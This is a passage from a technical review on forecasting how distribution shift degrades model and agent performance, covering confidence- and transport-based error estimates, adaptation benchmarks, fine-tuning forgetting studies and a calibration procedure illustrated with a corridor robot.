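The distance between P and Q is the same for every model, but the same shift can reduce two models' performance by very different amounts. Several methods therefore use the model's outputs on unlabelled inputs from Q. Most classifiers give a probability for each label, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. The simplest method uses average confidence as the estimate of accuracy, so an average of 0.9 gives an estimated error rate of 10 per cent.

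Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy in a new environment while correcting for models that are consistently overconfident or underconfident. It uses labelled data from the training environment to set a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of answers above that threshold in the new data is then the estimated accuracy. This works as long as answers given with the same confidence are equally likely to be correct in both environments.

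Another way to estimate a model's error rate on new inputs is to train a second model on the same data and measure how often the two disagree. However, models with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the estimate too low. If two models for a yes-or-no question are each wrong on 20 of 100 images and share 15 of those mistakes, they disagree on only 10, so the estimate is 10% when each model's error rate is 20%. Rosenfeld and Garg's method, Dis², uses disagreement to bound the error instead of estimating it. *ODD* modifies Dis² with the aim of making the bound more accurate but no less reliable.

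*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023) presents COT, which estimates the error rate as the EMD between the model's probabilities on the new inputs and the true labels in a sample of training-environment data. The distance from a prediction to a label is usually 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. Because this distance is always between probabilities, it avoids the problem of comparing metres with degrees. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) presents a variant that estimates the error rate as the share of predictions whose distance to the label they are moved to exceeds a threshold.

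Suppose half of the aisles in the training data were clear and half were blocked. A model then classifies 100 new images, each with 0.9 confidence.

| The model's answers | Right answers | True error | Average confidence | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clear, 50 blocked, 90 of them right | 50 clear, 50 blocked | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All clear | 50 clear, 50 blocked | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| All clear | 90 clear, 10 blocked | 10% | 10% | 50% |
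| 50 clear, 50 blocked, all of them wrong | 50 clear, 50 blocked | 100% | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, COT has to match half of the "clear" answers to "blocked" labels, each at a distance of 0.9. The other half are each at a distance of 0.1 from their labels, so the average is 0.5. COT detects that the model now answers "clear" far too often, even though its confidence has not dropped. In the third row, COT raises a false alarm, because most of the aisles really are clear. In the last row, both methods fail. The model's answers and the proportions of labels look the same as in the first row, so no method that uses only these could distinguish the two rows.

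In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that the estimate from average confidence is also an EMD, the distance from the model's probabilities to the labels the model chose. No other set of labels is closer to those probabilities, so the transport estimate can never be lower than the confidence estimate. They also prove that the true error rate is at least the EMD between the class proportions in the model's answers and those in the right answers. If half of the aisles are blocked and the model calls every aisle clear, at least half of its answers must be wrong.

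### Tests on images and radar

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways to estimate performance from a model's outputs alone. The best overall was the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities. With two labels, the scaled norm is 1 if the model is certain of every answer and uses both labels equally often, 0.71 if it is certain but always gives the same label, and 0.5 if it gives both labels a probability of 0.5 every time. Average confidence would not distinguish the first two cases, because it is 1 in both.

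In one set of tests, Deng and colleagues applied each model to many altered versions of a dataset and fitted a line relating each method's estimate to the true accuracy. Averaged over all the tests, the line explained 98 per cent of the variation in accuracy for the nuclear norm, 97 per cent for COT and 89 per cent for ATC. For one image network, ConvNeXt, tested on corrupted photographs, it explained 96 per cent for COT but only 41 per cent for ATC.

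These high figures come largely from data damaged in graded steps. The corrupted photographs, for instance, make up 95 datasets, covering 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, each at five strengths. A forecaster also has to know the line in advance, which requires labels for some of the altered data.

In a second set of tests, Deng and colleagues ranked many models on the same unlabelled data. A distance between datasets can't rank them because it is the same for every model. The table shows the average rank correlation with true accuracy. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are standard collections of photographs, and the last column is an average over three datasets that include tissue slides and wildlife photographs.

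| Estimate | ImageNet variants | CIFAR-10 variants | Three other shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.567 |
| ATC | 0.942 | 0.788 | 0.551 |
| COT | 0.879 | 0.850 | 0.814 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.856 |

ATC was the best of the four on ImageNet but the worst on the other shifts, where its threshold no longer suited the data. On the tissue slides, its correlation was 0.11. COT and the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest label in the new data was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, but average confidence still tracked accuracy closely.

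Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of data in *ODP-Bench* and reached a less favourable conclusion. They ran ten methods, including ATC, COT and the nuclear norm, on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most of the methods worked well on artificial damage to images but generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations, backgrounds or groups of people. Earlier studies had concentrated on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, as did many of the tests by Deng and colleagues.

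In one of the datasets, a model's confidence can be misleading. The training photographs show mostly blond women and black-haired men, but the test photographs show mostly blond men. A model that has learned to infer hair colour from sex may be confident in its answers and wrong about most of them. COT also has trouble here, because the proportions in the training labels no longer apply when nearly every correct answer is "blond".

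Transport did much better in the radar tests by Zang and colleagues. They used 71 recordings made off the Chinese coast in sea states 2 to 5. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording, then estimated its error rate on the other 70. The table gives the average error of these estimates in percentage points, with severe and mild failures weighted equally.

| Estimate | Target or no target | Five classes |
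|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.17 | 38.28 |
| ATC | 27.09 | 31.82 |
| Transport to the training labels | 3.76 | 9.51 |
| Transport with a threshold | 2.17 | 6.20 |

The confidence estimates were worst where the detectors failed most, which is when an operator most needs a warning. The transport methods assume that the proportions of targets and empty sea stay roughly the same, which Zang and colleagues consider reasonable for their radar. A sudden increase in shipping would violate this assumption. Zang and colleagues' methods make essentially the same comparison as COT and its thresholded variant, but they tested neither of those. The result therefore supports transport to the training labels in general more than it supports their own version.

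Many of the networks in these recent studies are older designs such as ResNet, so the studies don't show how well the methods work on the newest general-purpose models.

### From labels to actions

The estimates are easiest to apply to the part of an agent that recognises things. An engineer could use COT to estimate the error rate of a robot's obstacle detector from unlabelled images on the first day in a new building. Applying the estimates to the policy is harder, because a policy's probabilities describe how often it chooses each action, not how likely the action is to be right. In the corridor, the best policy commands "forward" with probability 1 in training and after all three changes, so its average confidence is 100 per cent even under Change C, where the robot never reaches the goal.

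Agreement between policies has the same weakness, since two policies trained in the original corridor would both command "forward" under Change C. Policies can also disagree without harm, for example when one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right.

The assumption of stable proportions is also less safe for agents, because their actions affect which states they encounter. Suppose a robot steered left and right equally often in training, but a worn wheel now pulls it to the left, so it must steer right 80 per cent of the time to stay on course. Even if the policy chooses every action correctly and with complete confidence, COT compares those actions with the even split from training and estimates an error rate of 30 per cent.

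Even an accurate error rate isn't enough to predict lost return, which also depends on where the errors occur. A missed obstacle may delay a robot by a few seconds in an open hall but end its run beside a stairwell.

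## Predicting how much relearning a change demands

Estimates of the performance drop describe an agent that keeps its old policy. They don't measure how much the agent could gain by relearning, or how long that would take. In the corridor, two changes with the same EMD are at opposite extremes in this respect.

### Equal distances and unequal recoveries

Change B with k = 5 and Change C both have an EMD of 1.8 cells, and the old policy fails under both. To compare them in finite numbers, we can again use a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for every step after the robot reaches the goal. The old policy then has a discounted return of 12.0 in training.

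| Change | EMD, cells | Old policy's return | Best possible return | Gain from relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 0 |
| B, k = 5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 1.8 | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Swapping the commands restores the full return under Change C, but even a perfect learner's return stays at 0.4 under Change B. Change B therefore belongs with Change A, where the return drops but there is nothing to relearn. A forecaster who treated EMD as a measure of relearning would wrongly put Change B level with Change C.

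How long relearning takes depends on how soon the learner tries the right command, so the gain from relearning doesn't measure it. Suppose the robot picks "back" at random once in 100 commands. Under Change C, it takes 111 commands on average before "back" first moves it towards the goal. A robot that tries both commands equally often needs 2.2. A robot that stores a separate preference for each cell has to repeat the discovery in at least nine cells, but EMD is 1.8 in all these cases.

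A change can lead to wasted steps even when it leaves nothing to relearn. After Change A, the robot's return falls, and without evidence that its policy is still the best, it may try other actions. Each time it tries "back", it loses 2.5 steps on average, one for the command and 1.5 to regain the lost ground. A hundred such trials use 250 steps without improving the policy.

### A new key and two changes to lava

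Balloch measured adaptation in NovGrid, a set of small grid worlds that change partway through training. The agents can't see the change until they encounter it. In one world, a yellow key opens a door before the change, and only a blue key opens it afterwards. In another, stepping on lava ends the episode with a reward of −1 until the lava becomes safe, which opens a shortcut. In a third test, safe lava becomes harmful.

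Balloch compared three agents. PPO is a standard algorithm that adjusts its policy directly from the rewards it receives. DreamerV2 also trains a neural network to predict the effects of its actions and practises on those predictions. WorldCloner, which Balloch developed, learns explicit rules about the environment, revises them when they fail, and practises in a simulation based on the new rules.

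| Change | Order of adaptation |
|---|---|
| Blue key replaces yellow | Dreamer, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| Lava becomes safe | WorldCloner, then PPO; Dreamer never found the shortcut |
| Lava becomes harmful | Dreamer and WorldCloner together; PPO was slower and never reached the best performance |

The results are averages over only three runs, so a narrow lead is weak evidence that one method is better. Dreamer's failure to find the shortcut is harder to explain by chance.

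In Balloch's experiments, Dreamer failed only when the lava became safe, whereas PPO adapted to that change but never fully adapted to harmful lava. A divergence calculated from the environments alone therefore can't rank the changes correctly for every agent, and it can't predict which agent adapts first. Balloch did not calculate a divergence for any of the changes, so the experiments did not test how well one predicts adaptation.

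The two lava changes also take place in the same maze and, as far as the lava is concerned, are the reverse of each other. JS, total variation and EMD are therefore the same for both changes at any given state and action. Yet Dreamer adapted fully to one change and missed the other.

An average over the states that the old policy visits does separate the two changes. It is positive when lava becomes harmful, because the old policy walks into it, and zero when lava becomes safe, because the old policy still avoids it. As with the new door in the warehouse, the shortcut can't be detected from the zero.

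In another experiment, Balloch tested eleven exploration methods, which make an agent try actions it would not otherwise choose. After ten million steps, the lava became safe. The agent found the shortcut and performed better than before with some methods, but not with others.

Harmful lava always ended the episode, so a single step onto safe lava proves that something has changed, and KL(Q‖P) is infinite there. But an agent that steps onto lava once in 10,000 episodes will take about 10,000 episodes on average to discover the change, while one that does so once in 100 episodes will take about 100. KL doesn't include this waiting time, which depends on the agent's policy.

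An agent's performance before a change also did not reliably predict its performance afterwards. The two appeared somewhat correlated when Balloch lengthened the thighs of a simulated walking robot, but there was no such pattern when the key changed.

### Which environment the old data cover

How much new data a learner needs can also depend on the direction of the change. Suppose a robot has to learn to brake whenever an obstacle is less than 0.8 metres away. In training, its distance readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, and after a change they all lie between 0.4 and 0.6 metres. The robot has already learned to brake at these distances, so it needs no new data.

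In the reverse case, the robot trains only on readings between 0.4 and 0.6 metres, where braking is always right, and then gets readings between 0 and 1 metre. It has never seen a case in which it should keep going, so it can't tell from its old data whether the limit is 0.65 or 0.95 metres. With 50 new readings, each labelled with the right decision, the robot could estimate the limit as halfway between the farthest "brake" and the nearest "keep going". Its average error would be about 1 centimetre, and 100 readings would halve this.

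EMD between the two sets of readings is 0.2 metres and total variation is 0.8 in both directions, but KL(Q‖P) depends on the direction. It is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, when the robot starts with the wide range of readings, and infinite when it starts with the narrow one. The infinite value means that the training data don't cover all the new situations, but it doesn't measure how many readings the robot needs.

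### Changes in the set of solutions

Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, tried to measure difficulty more directly by comparing the solutions of a task before and after a change. A solution is any sequence of actions that completes the task. They group solutions by length and add two quantities: the number of solutions before the change minus the number after it, and how far the solutions from before the change differ, action by action, from the nearest ones after it. They then divide by the number of solutions.

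Unlike EMD, this measure can show an improvement, because its value can be negative if the change adds solutions. It also doesn't need an optimal agent as a reference, which Nikonova and colleagues see as a practical advantage over earlier theories.

They tested it on 12 changes to Science Birds, a clone of the video game Angry Birds. For each change, they took 100 levels and had 50 randomly initialised agents play them with and without the change for 100 episodes. They calculated the distance from the solutions these agents found, and classed the change as easy if the distance was 0 or less, medium if it was above 0 but at most 0.3, and hard otherwise. They then ran agents designed to cope with novelty on more than 1,000 levels per change. The middle column of the table averages these agents' results for the individual changes.

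| Predicted difficulty | Average change in passing rate, % | Average passing rate after the change, % |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 changes) | −1.3 | 39.5 |
| Medium (5 changes) | −10.8 | 38.7 |
| Hard (3 changes) | −19.3 | 22.1 |

The averages fall in the predicted order, although the passing rates after easy and medium changes are almost equal. Across the 12 changes, the correlation between the distance and the change in passing rate is −0.70. Much of this correlation comes from two changes. One had the largest distance, 0.76, and lowered the passing rate by 35, while the other had a distance of −0.15 and raised it by 20. Without these two, the correlation is −0.26, which could easily arise by chance with ten changes.

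Nikonova and colleagues also note that the measure misclassified two changes. One classed as easy lowered the passing rate by 13, and one classed as medium lowered it by only 2. They suspect the randomness of the sampling agents or the small number of levels. The passing rate shows how well these agents coped, not how long they took to adapt, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how much relearning a change requires.

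The measure can also give the same distance to a task that needs a new solution and a task that no longer has one. Suppose the corridor commands always work and the robot may give at most nine. In training, the only solution is "forward" nine times. If the commands swap, the only solution is "back" nine times. There is still one solution, but every action differs as much as possible, so the distance is 1. If a wall blocks the corridor instead, there is no solution, and the distance is also 1.

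Random agents also rarely find long solutions. A robot that chooses its commands at random picks nine correct ones in a row once in 512 attempts, and thirty about once in a billion. The method is therefore better suited to a game like Angry Birds, where a few shots decide a level, than to a long route through a warehouse.

### Edits to the agent's own program

Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, proposes measuring difficulty by how much of an agent's program has to change. The ideal version of the measure is

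K(new program | old program) / K(new program).

The new program is the shortest one that performs well enough after the change. K(new program) is the length of the shortest code that produces it, and K(new program | old program) is the length of the shortest code that produces it from the old program. No general procedure can calculate K, so Alspector suggests using the lengths of compressed descriptions instead. These could describe a network of facts and relations, a fitted formula or the connection strengths of a neural network.

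In the corridor, the old program is "always forward". Changes A and B require no edits to it, and Change C requires one edit, which makes it "always back". This measure therefore groups Change B with Change A rather than with Change C, as a measure of relearning should.

However, the number of edits is a poor measure of how much work a particular learner must do. A robot with a separate preference for each cell must revise nine entries, but nine identical entries compress to almost the same length as one, so the compressed length barely reflects the extra revisions that slow this robot down. Alspector also allows an approximation that subtracts the length of the old description from the length of the new one. When the codes for the two commands are equally long, this gives zero for Change C.

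Even a small edit can be hard to find. When Balloch made the lava safe, correcting a single fact would have revealed the shortcut, but Dreamer never found it. Computing the ratio also requires a program that already works after the change, and a forecaster usually doesn't have one. Alspector suggests that in a simulation, developers who know all the possible changes could build a near-optimal agent for comparison.

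Alspector gives only notional examples, including one about what people had to learn about the new coronavirus. Knowing that it was infectious was enough to justify quarantine and hand-washing, learning that it spread through the air led to masks, and developing vaccines required knowing its molecular structure. The example illustrates that the amount of editing depends on the task. Alspector reports no measured edit distances or adaptation times, and writes that the framework still needs theoretical and experimental work.

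A real case supports the idea that a large shift may need only a small repair. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes a planning system for an underwater vehicle that engineers developed in a simulator, where the sensor readings changed only when the situation did. At sea, noise alone changes the readings, which could have kept the system replanning constantly. The engineers added a step that groups similar readings together, and the existing planner then worked in open water. Because people found the repair, the case doesn't show that the vehicle could have learned it quickly.

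Doctor and colleagues use the case to argue that an environment's complexity differs from the difficulty of a particular change within it. They also separate the parts of complexity that depend on the agent from those that don't, and argue that a measure needs both.

### Forgetting as a cost of adaptation

An agent can adapt quickly but lose old skills in the process. This matters if the training environment may return or if the agent has several tasks. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and some of the best evidence that a divergence can track it comes from language models.

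In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of training a model on a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old skills.

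To explain the difference, they looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best they found was

average of KL( π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) over inputs x from the new task,

where π₀ is the original model and π is the trained one.

Most of the evidence comes from a toy problem in which a small network has to tell even digits from odd ones. Any digit of the right kind counts as a correct answer, so many policies are correct, and equally accurate ones can be at very different distances from the original network. Suppose the original network sees an even digit and gives each even answer a probability of 0.18 and each odd answer 0.02. After training, two networks both give even answers with a total probability of 0.99. The first spreads this equally over the five even digits, and its KL from the original is 0.14 nats. The second puts 0.98 on the answer "0"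 and divides the remaining 0.01 among the other four even digits, and its KL is 3.00 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network on digits and pictures of clothing together, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. They produced about 500 networks with each of five training methods. For each predictor, the table shows the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained.

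| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ trained) | 0.96 |
| KL(trained ‖ original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Changes in the network's weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Changes in its internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The table doesn't include JS or EMD. EMD needs a ground distance between answers, and there is no obvious one here, since "2" is no closer to being right than "8" when the picture shows a 4.

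An experiment that changed KL directly provides stronger evidence than the correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a network on correct answers chosen to keep KL as low as possible. It forgot less than a network trained with reinforcement learning. At least in this toy problem, the advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from staying close to the original policy, not from anything else about the method.

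For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They also write that they don't know why a large KL on the new task damages old skills, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

### A weaker correlation in a second study

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) studied the same question at the same time. They also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, but KL tracked the forgetting less closely. They trained Llama and Qwen models on three tasks: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, and Countdown, which requires combining numbers to reach a target. After training on one task, they measured the average drop in accuracy on the other two and on additional mathematics and safety tests.

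They estimated KL for two of the smaller models, with three training methods on each task. One method was reinforcement learning, and the other two were supervised fine-tuning, one on the original model's own correct answers and one on correct answers from a much larger model. The overall correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. The single-task correlations in the table are calculated from the values they published.

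| New task | Range of KL | Range of forgetting, percentage points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.5 to 61.1 | 0.6 to 26.2 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | 0.4 to 48.4 | 0.3 to 34.6 | 0.90 |
| Countdown | 34.9 to 1,254.7 | −0.6 to 29.5 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.4 to 1,254.7 | −0.6 to 34.6 | 0.52 |

Pooling the tasks lowers the correlation because KL is on a very different scale for Countdown. One model had a KL of 70.6 and lost no old skills after reinforcement learning on Countdown, but had a KL of 48.4 and lost 28.9 points after supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge. Answer length may be part of the reason, because the KL of an answer adds up over its words. A single KL threshold is therefore unreliable for forecasting across different tasks.

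The high correlations within each task are also less impressive than they look. Each is based on six trained models and mainly reflects the difference between reinforcement learning, which had low KL and little forgetting, and the two kinds of fine-tuning. Between the two kinds of fine-tuning, the one with the higher KL caused more forgetting in just two of six cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that the relation between KL and forgetting is still not fully understood.

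The published figures also use different scales. Shenfeld and colleagues report R², the share of variation explained, while Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52, which has to be squared for comparison. Squaring it gives 0.27, against 0.71 for Shenfeld and colleagues' language models and 0.96 for their toy problem. Part of the difference may be that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, while Chen and colleagues calculated a linear correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues also used a single language model, and Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples.

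In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2026) summarises both studies but gives 0.96 as the result across several kinds of training, without mentioning that it comes from the toy problem. For language models, 0.71 or the lower figures of Chen and colleagues are better starting points.

### What can be known before training

Both studies use KL to compare two policies rather than two environments. One of those policies exists only after training, so an engineer can't calculate the KL in advance from logs of the training and changed environments, but can monitor it during training as a warning of forgetting.

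The training method also has a large effect on how much accuracy a model loses on other tasks. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Countdown in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from the larger model raised its Countdown accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its average accuracy on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised its Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks.

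A proof by Shenfeld and colleagues does contain a quantity that an engineer can estimate before training. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the old policy gives a right answer to a particular input with probability p. Of all the policies that are always right on this input, the one closest to the old policy has

KL(new policy ‖ old policy) = ln(1/p).

If the old policy answers correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent, it needs 1/p attempts on average to get its first right answer. The smallest possible KL divergence of an always-correct policy from the old one is the natural logarithm of that number, which is 0.69 nats when p is 0.5 and 4.6 nats when p is 0.01.

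The same reasoning applies to the robot after Change C if we count "back" as the right answer in each cell. A policy that always commands "forward" has p = 0, so the KL is infinite, and a robot that learns only from its own commands would never discover the swap. With p = 0.01, the robot first tries "back" after 100 commands on average.

This is only a lower limit on how far the policy must move. It doesn't include the practice needed after the first success, and training may move the policy much farther than necessary. The limit also uses the direction of KL that tracked forgetting slightly less well in the toy problem. Neither study tested whether p, measured before training, predicts how long relearning takes or how much the model forgets.

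Chen and colleagues varied a distance in advance in a simple simulation. Their policy was a mixture of two bell curves along a line. One curve represented old skills, and the other had to move to the position of a new task. The moving curve and its target had the same width, so the distance between their centres equals their earth mover's distance. At a distance of 3, a rule that imitates reinforcement learning moved the curve to its target and left the old skills almost intact. At distances from 4 to 6, the rule damaged the old skills, and the damage increased with distance.

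This is direct evidence that a longer move can cause more forgetting, but it was tested in only one dimension and with one type of change. The result also depends on how the policy stores its skills. When a single bell curve represented both old and new skills, the rule that imitates reinforcement learning caused more forgetting of the old skills than the rule that imitates supervised fine-tuning (0.70 versus 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1).

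## Making a forecast and checking it

An engineer can use a distance in nats or cells to forecast adaptation only after learning how it relates to steps, reward or hours. To learn this, the engineer deliberately changes the environment, measures each change and observes what happens to the agent. The procedure has eight steps.

1. Name the agent, the outcome and the budget of time or data.
2. Build a set of deliberate changes of several kinds.
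3. Measure each shift and run the agent on it.
4. Fit a simple curve that rises with the distance.
5. Test the curve on whole kinds of change that played no part in the fit.
6. Compare its errors with those of forecasts that use no distance.
7. State the forecast for the new change as an interval.
8. Record the forecast and, later, the result.

### Choosing the outcome and the changes

A usable forecast is specific enough to turn out wrong, such as "the policy 'always forward', without relearning, will take 13 to 17 steps on average over its first 200 journeys". "The robot will cope with the new floor" is too vague. A forecast of adaptation also needs a limit on training steps, so that runs that never recover count as failures. For example, it could predict the share of training runs that reach 95 per cent of the best return within 10,000 steps.

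Some outcomes are easier to forecast in parts. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a robot arm, using between 12 and 200 demonstrations, and ran them 930 times on the real arm. In 47 per cent of the runs with SmolVLA, one of the four, the arm never moved. SmolVLA's error on unseen demonstrations had little relation to how often the arm started moving (rank correlation −0.18) but a strong one to success once it had started (−0.81). The demonstrations couldn't reveal a failure to start, because the human demonstrator always moved.

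For robot arms, *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) suggests varying the number and positions of objects, the textures, the lighting and the camera's position. In the corridor, the kinds of change might be a weaker drive, throws backward, a faulty position sensor and swapped commands. Each kind needs several sizes. The set should also include an improvement and a change that ought to have no effect, because a curve fitted only to harmful changes predicts harm at every distance.

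Intuition is a poor guide to which changes matter. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, describe a grasping robot that succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions. A change in table height cut success to about 10 per cent, although a shift of a few centimetres would seem harmless because the training data included many object positions. A person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

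Each change also needs enough runs, because a success rate from ten runs is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, according to Cowling. The logs should all have the same length and bins, so that the noise floor is the same for every change.

### Calibration in the corridor

Suppose the engineer weakens the robot's drive in four stages and runs the old policy at each.

| Success rate of "forward" | EMD, cells | Average steps to goal | 1 / steps |
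|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 11.25 | 0.0889 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 12.9 | 0.0778 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 15 | 0.0667 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 18 | 0.0556 |

A straight line fits badly. The best one through the four points gives 19.9 steps at an EMD of 0.5, where the true figure is 22.5. The last column falls by 0.0111 in every row, which leads back to the crossing-time formula,

steps = 1 / (0.1 − EMD/9) = 9 / (0.9 − EMD).

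The curve fits all four points exactly, but real measurements would scatter around it. Four points are too few to justify a curve much more complicated than this one.

If the engineer removes the row for 0.6 and fits the curve to the other three, the curve still gives 15 steps. This test shows only that the curve works for a drive of intermediate strength, and other kinds of change are a harder test.

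| Held-out change | EMD, cells | Forecast, steps | True steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forward" always succeeds | 0.1 | 11.25 | 9 |
| Change B, k = 1 | 0.6 | 30 | 30 |
| "Forward" jumps two cells with probability 0.45, otherwise no movement | 0.9 | infinite | 11.1 |
| Change C | 1.8 | infinite | infinite |

The curve treats the improvement in the first row as harm, because EMD has no sign.

A signed measure handles this case. Lost progress is the average movement in training minus the average movement after the change. For a weaker drive it equals EMD, so the same curve fits. When "forward" always succeeds, lost progress is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the curve gives 9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 9 steps. For the two-cell jumps, lost progress is zero and the forecast is 10 steps. That is much better than infinity but still 1.1 steps too low, because a robot next to the goal wastes half of its last jump.

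A value-weighted measure repairs both. It uses δ, the fall in the expected value of the next state. If each command sets the robot back by δ steps on average, the crossing time T is 10 + δT, so

T = 10 / (1 − δ).

When "forward" always succeeds, δ is −0.1 × 1.11 = −0.111, and T is 9. With the two-cell jumps, δ is zero except in the cell next to the goal, where it is 0.5. The robot gives 2.2 of its 11.1 commands there, so the average δ is 0.1 and T is 11.1. But as with the return-gap identity, the engineer has to know which cells the robot visits after the change.

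### Holding out whole kinds of change

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test on image classifiers in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. They fitted straight lines that predicted the loss of accuracy from a distance between datasets. To avoid leaking information from the fit to the test, they put all shifts with known similarities in the same group. Two groups contained artificially damaged photographs, and the third contained natural shifts, such as sketches and video frames.

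One of the distances was the Fréchet distance, which is the 2-Wasserstein distance between normal distributions fitted to a network's internal features. Like most of the others, it was of some use on unfamiliar kinds of artificial damage. On the natural shifts, it did worse than the classifier's average confidence, which needs no fitting. The best predictor was the difference between average confidence on the old data and on the new, which reduced the error on natural shifts by 46 per cent. The networks are old, so the size of the errors is of little use for judging current models, but a random split of the same data would have hidden the failure on natural shifts.

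How well a predictor works can even depend on the direction of the shift. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, a 2022 comparison of many such predictors, found that performance on damaged images predicted accuracy better when a model moved from artificial to real data than from real to artificial.

### Forecasts that use no distance

A curve is useful only if it beats simpler forecasts. The simplest forecast assumes that nothing will change. Another adds the average drop from past changes, which is 4.3 steps in the corridor calibration. For the improved drive, the no-change forecast gives 10 steps and is off by 1, while the average-drop forecast gives 14.3 and is off by 5.3. The EMD curve is off by 2.25, so in this case an engineer would have done better to assume no change.

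Other easy-to-compute quantities can serve as baselines. In Cowling's experiment, the error on unseen demonstrations had a rank correlation of −0.88 with real success for ACT, one of the four policies, but the number of training demonstrations alone would produce a correlation of about −0.89. Among ACT policies trained on the same demonstrations, the error had no significant relation to success.

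The hardest baseline to beat is a short trial in the changed environment. Suppose the success rate has fallen to 0.6 and the engineer records 100 "forward" commands to estimate EMD. Even if the curve is perfect, the forecast has a standard error of 1.2 steps. But those 100 commands make up nearly seven journeys, and timing the journeys gives an average with the same standard error. The trial also doesn't require a ground distance, a curve or the assumption that the change resembles earlier ones.

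A short trial therefore takes less effort and works better than any distance when the change has already happened, the robot can run safely, and the outcome appears within the trial. A distance is more useful when a trial would be dangerous, when the change exists only as a plan or a simulation, or when there are too many candidate changes to try. Rare accidents are also hard to find by trial. A robot that has an accident in one journey in ten has a 4 per cent chance of completing 30 journeys without one. A trial of the old policy also can't measure how hard adaptation will be, because that requires the agent to start learning.

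With a simulator, the engineer can make a few real trials go further. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, repeat each real trial in simulation under matching conditions and use the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated trials:

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) over the matched pairs.

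Suppose a policy succeeds in 70 per cent of 1,000 additional simulated trials. In 40 matched pairs, it succeeds in 55 per cent of the real trials and 65 per cent of the simulated ones. The simulator overestimates success by 10 percentage points in these pairs, so the estimated real success rate is 70 − 10 = 60 per cent. A poor simulator widens the confidence interval, but the interval remains valid as long as the trials are a random sample of the conditions of interest. Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials to get similar intervals, but in one example the simulator was too inaccurate to reduce the number of real trials needed.

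### Rank correlation and error in real units

Researchers often report rank correlation, which measures how well a forecast orders the cases. It is 1 if the forecast puts them all in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. This can be enough for deciding which change to prepare for first, but it doesn't show whether the robot will arrive on time. Doubling every predicted loss in the corridor would make the forecasts for the four weaker drives 12.5, 15.7, 20 and 26 steps. The rank correlation would still be 1, but the last forecast would be 8 steps too high.

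Majumdar and colleagues report both kinds of score. Their method edits camera images to show a change, such as blue lighting, and measures how far each edited image is from the training images in the policy's internal representation. The predicted failure rate is the share of edited images beyond a threshold distance. They set this threshold so that the prediction is correct in ordinary conditions. They tested two policies on twelve real changes.

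| Policy | Rank correlation | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of motion planning and a learned policy | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Standard diffusion policy | 0.7 | 0.19 |

The rank correlations are similar, but the second error, 0.19, is nearly twice the first. Majumdar and colleagues consider it roughly within the noise of about 20 runs per change. But that noise averages at most about 0.09, so it could explain most of the first error but not the second. The method also can't detect a change that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object.

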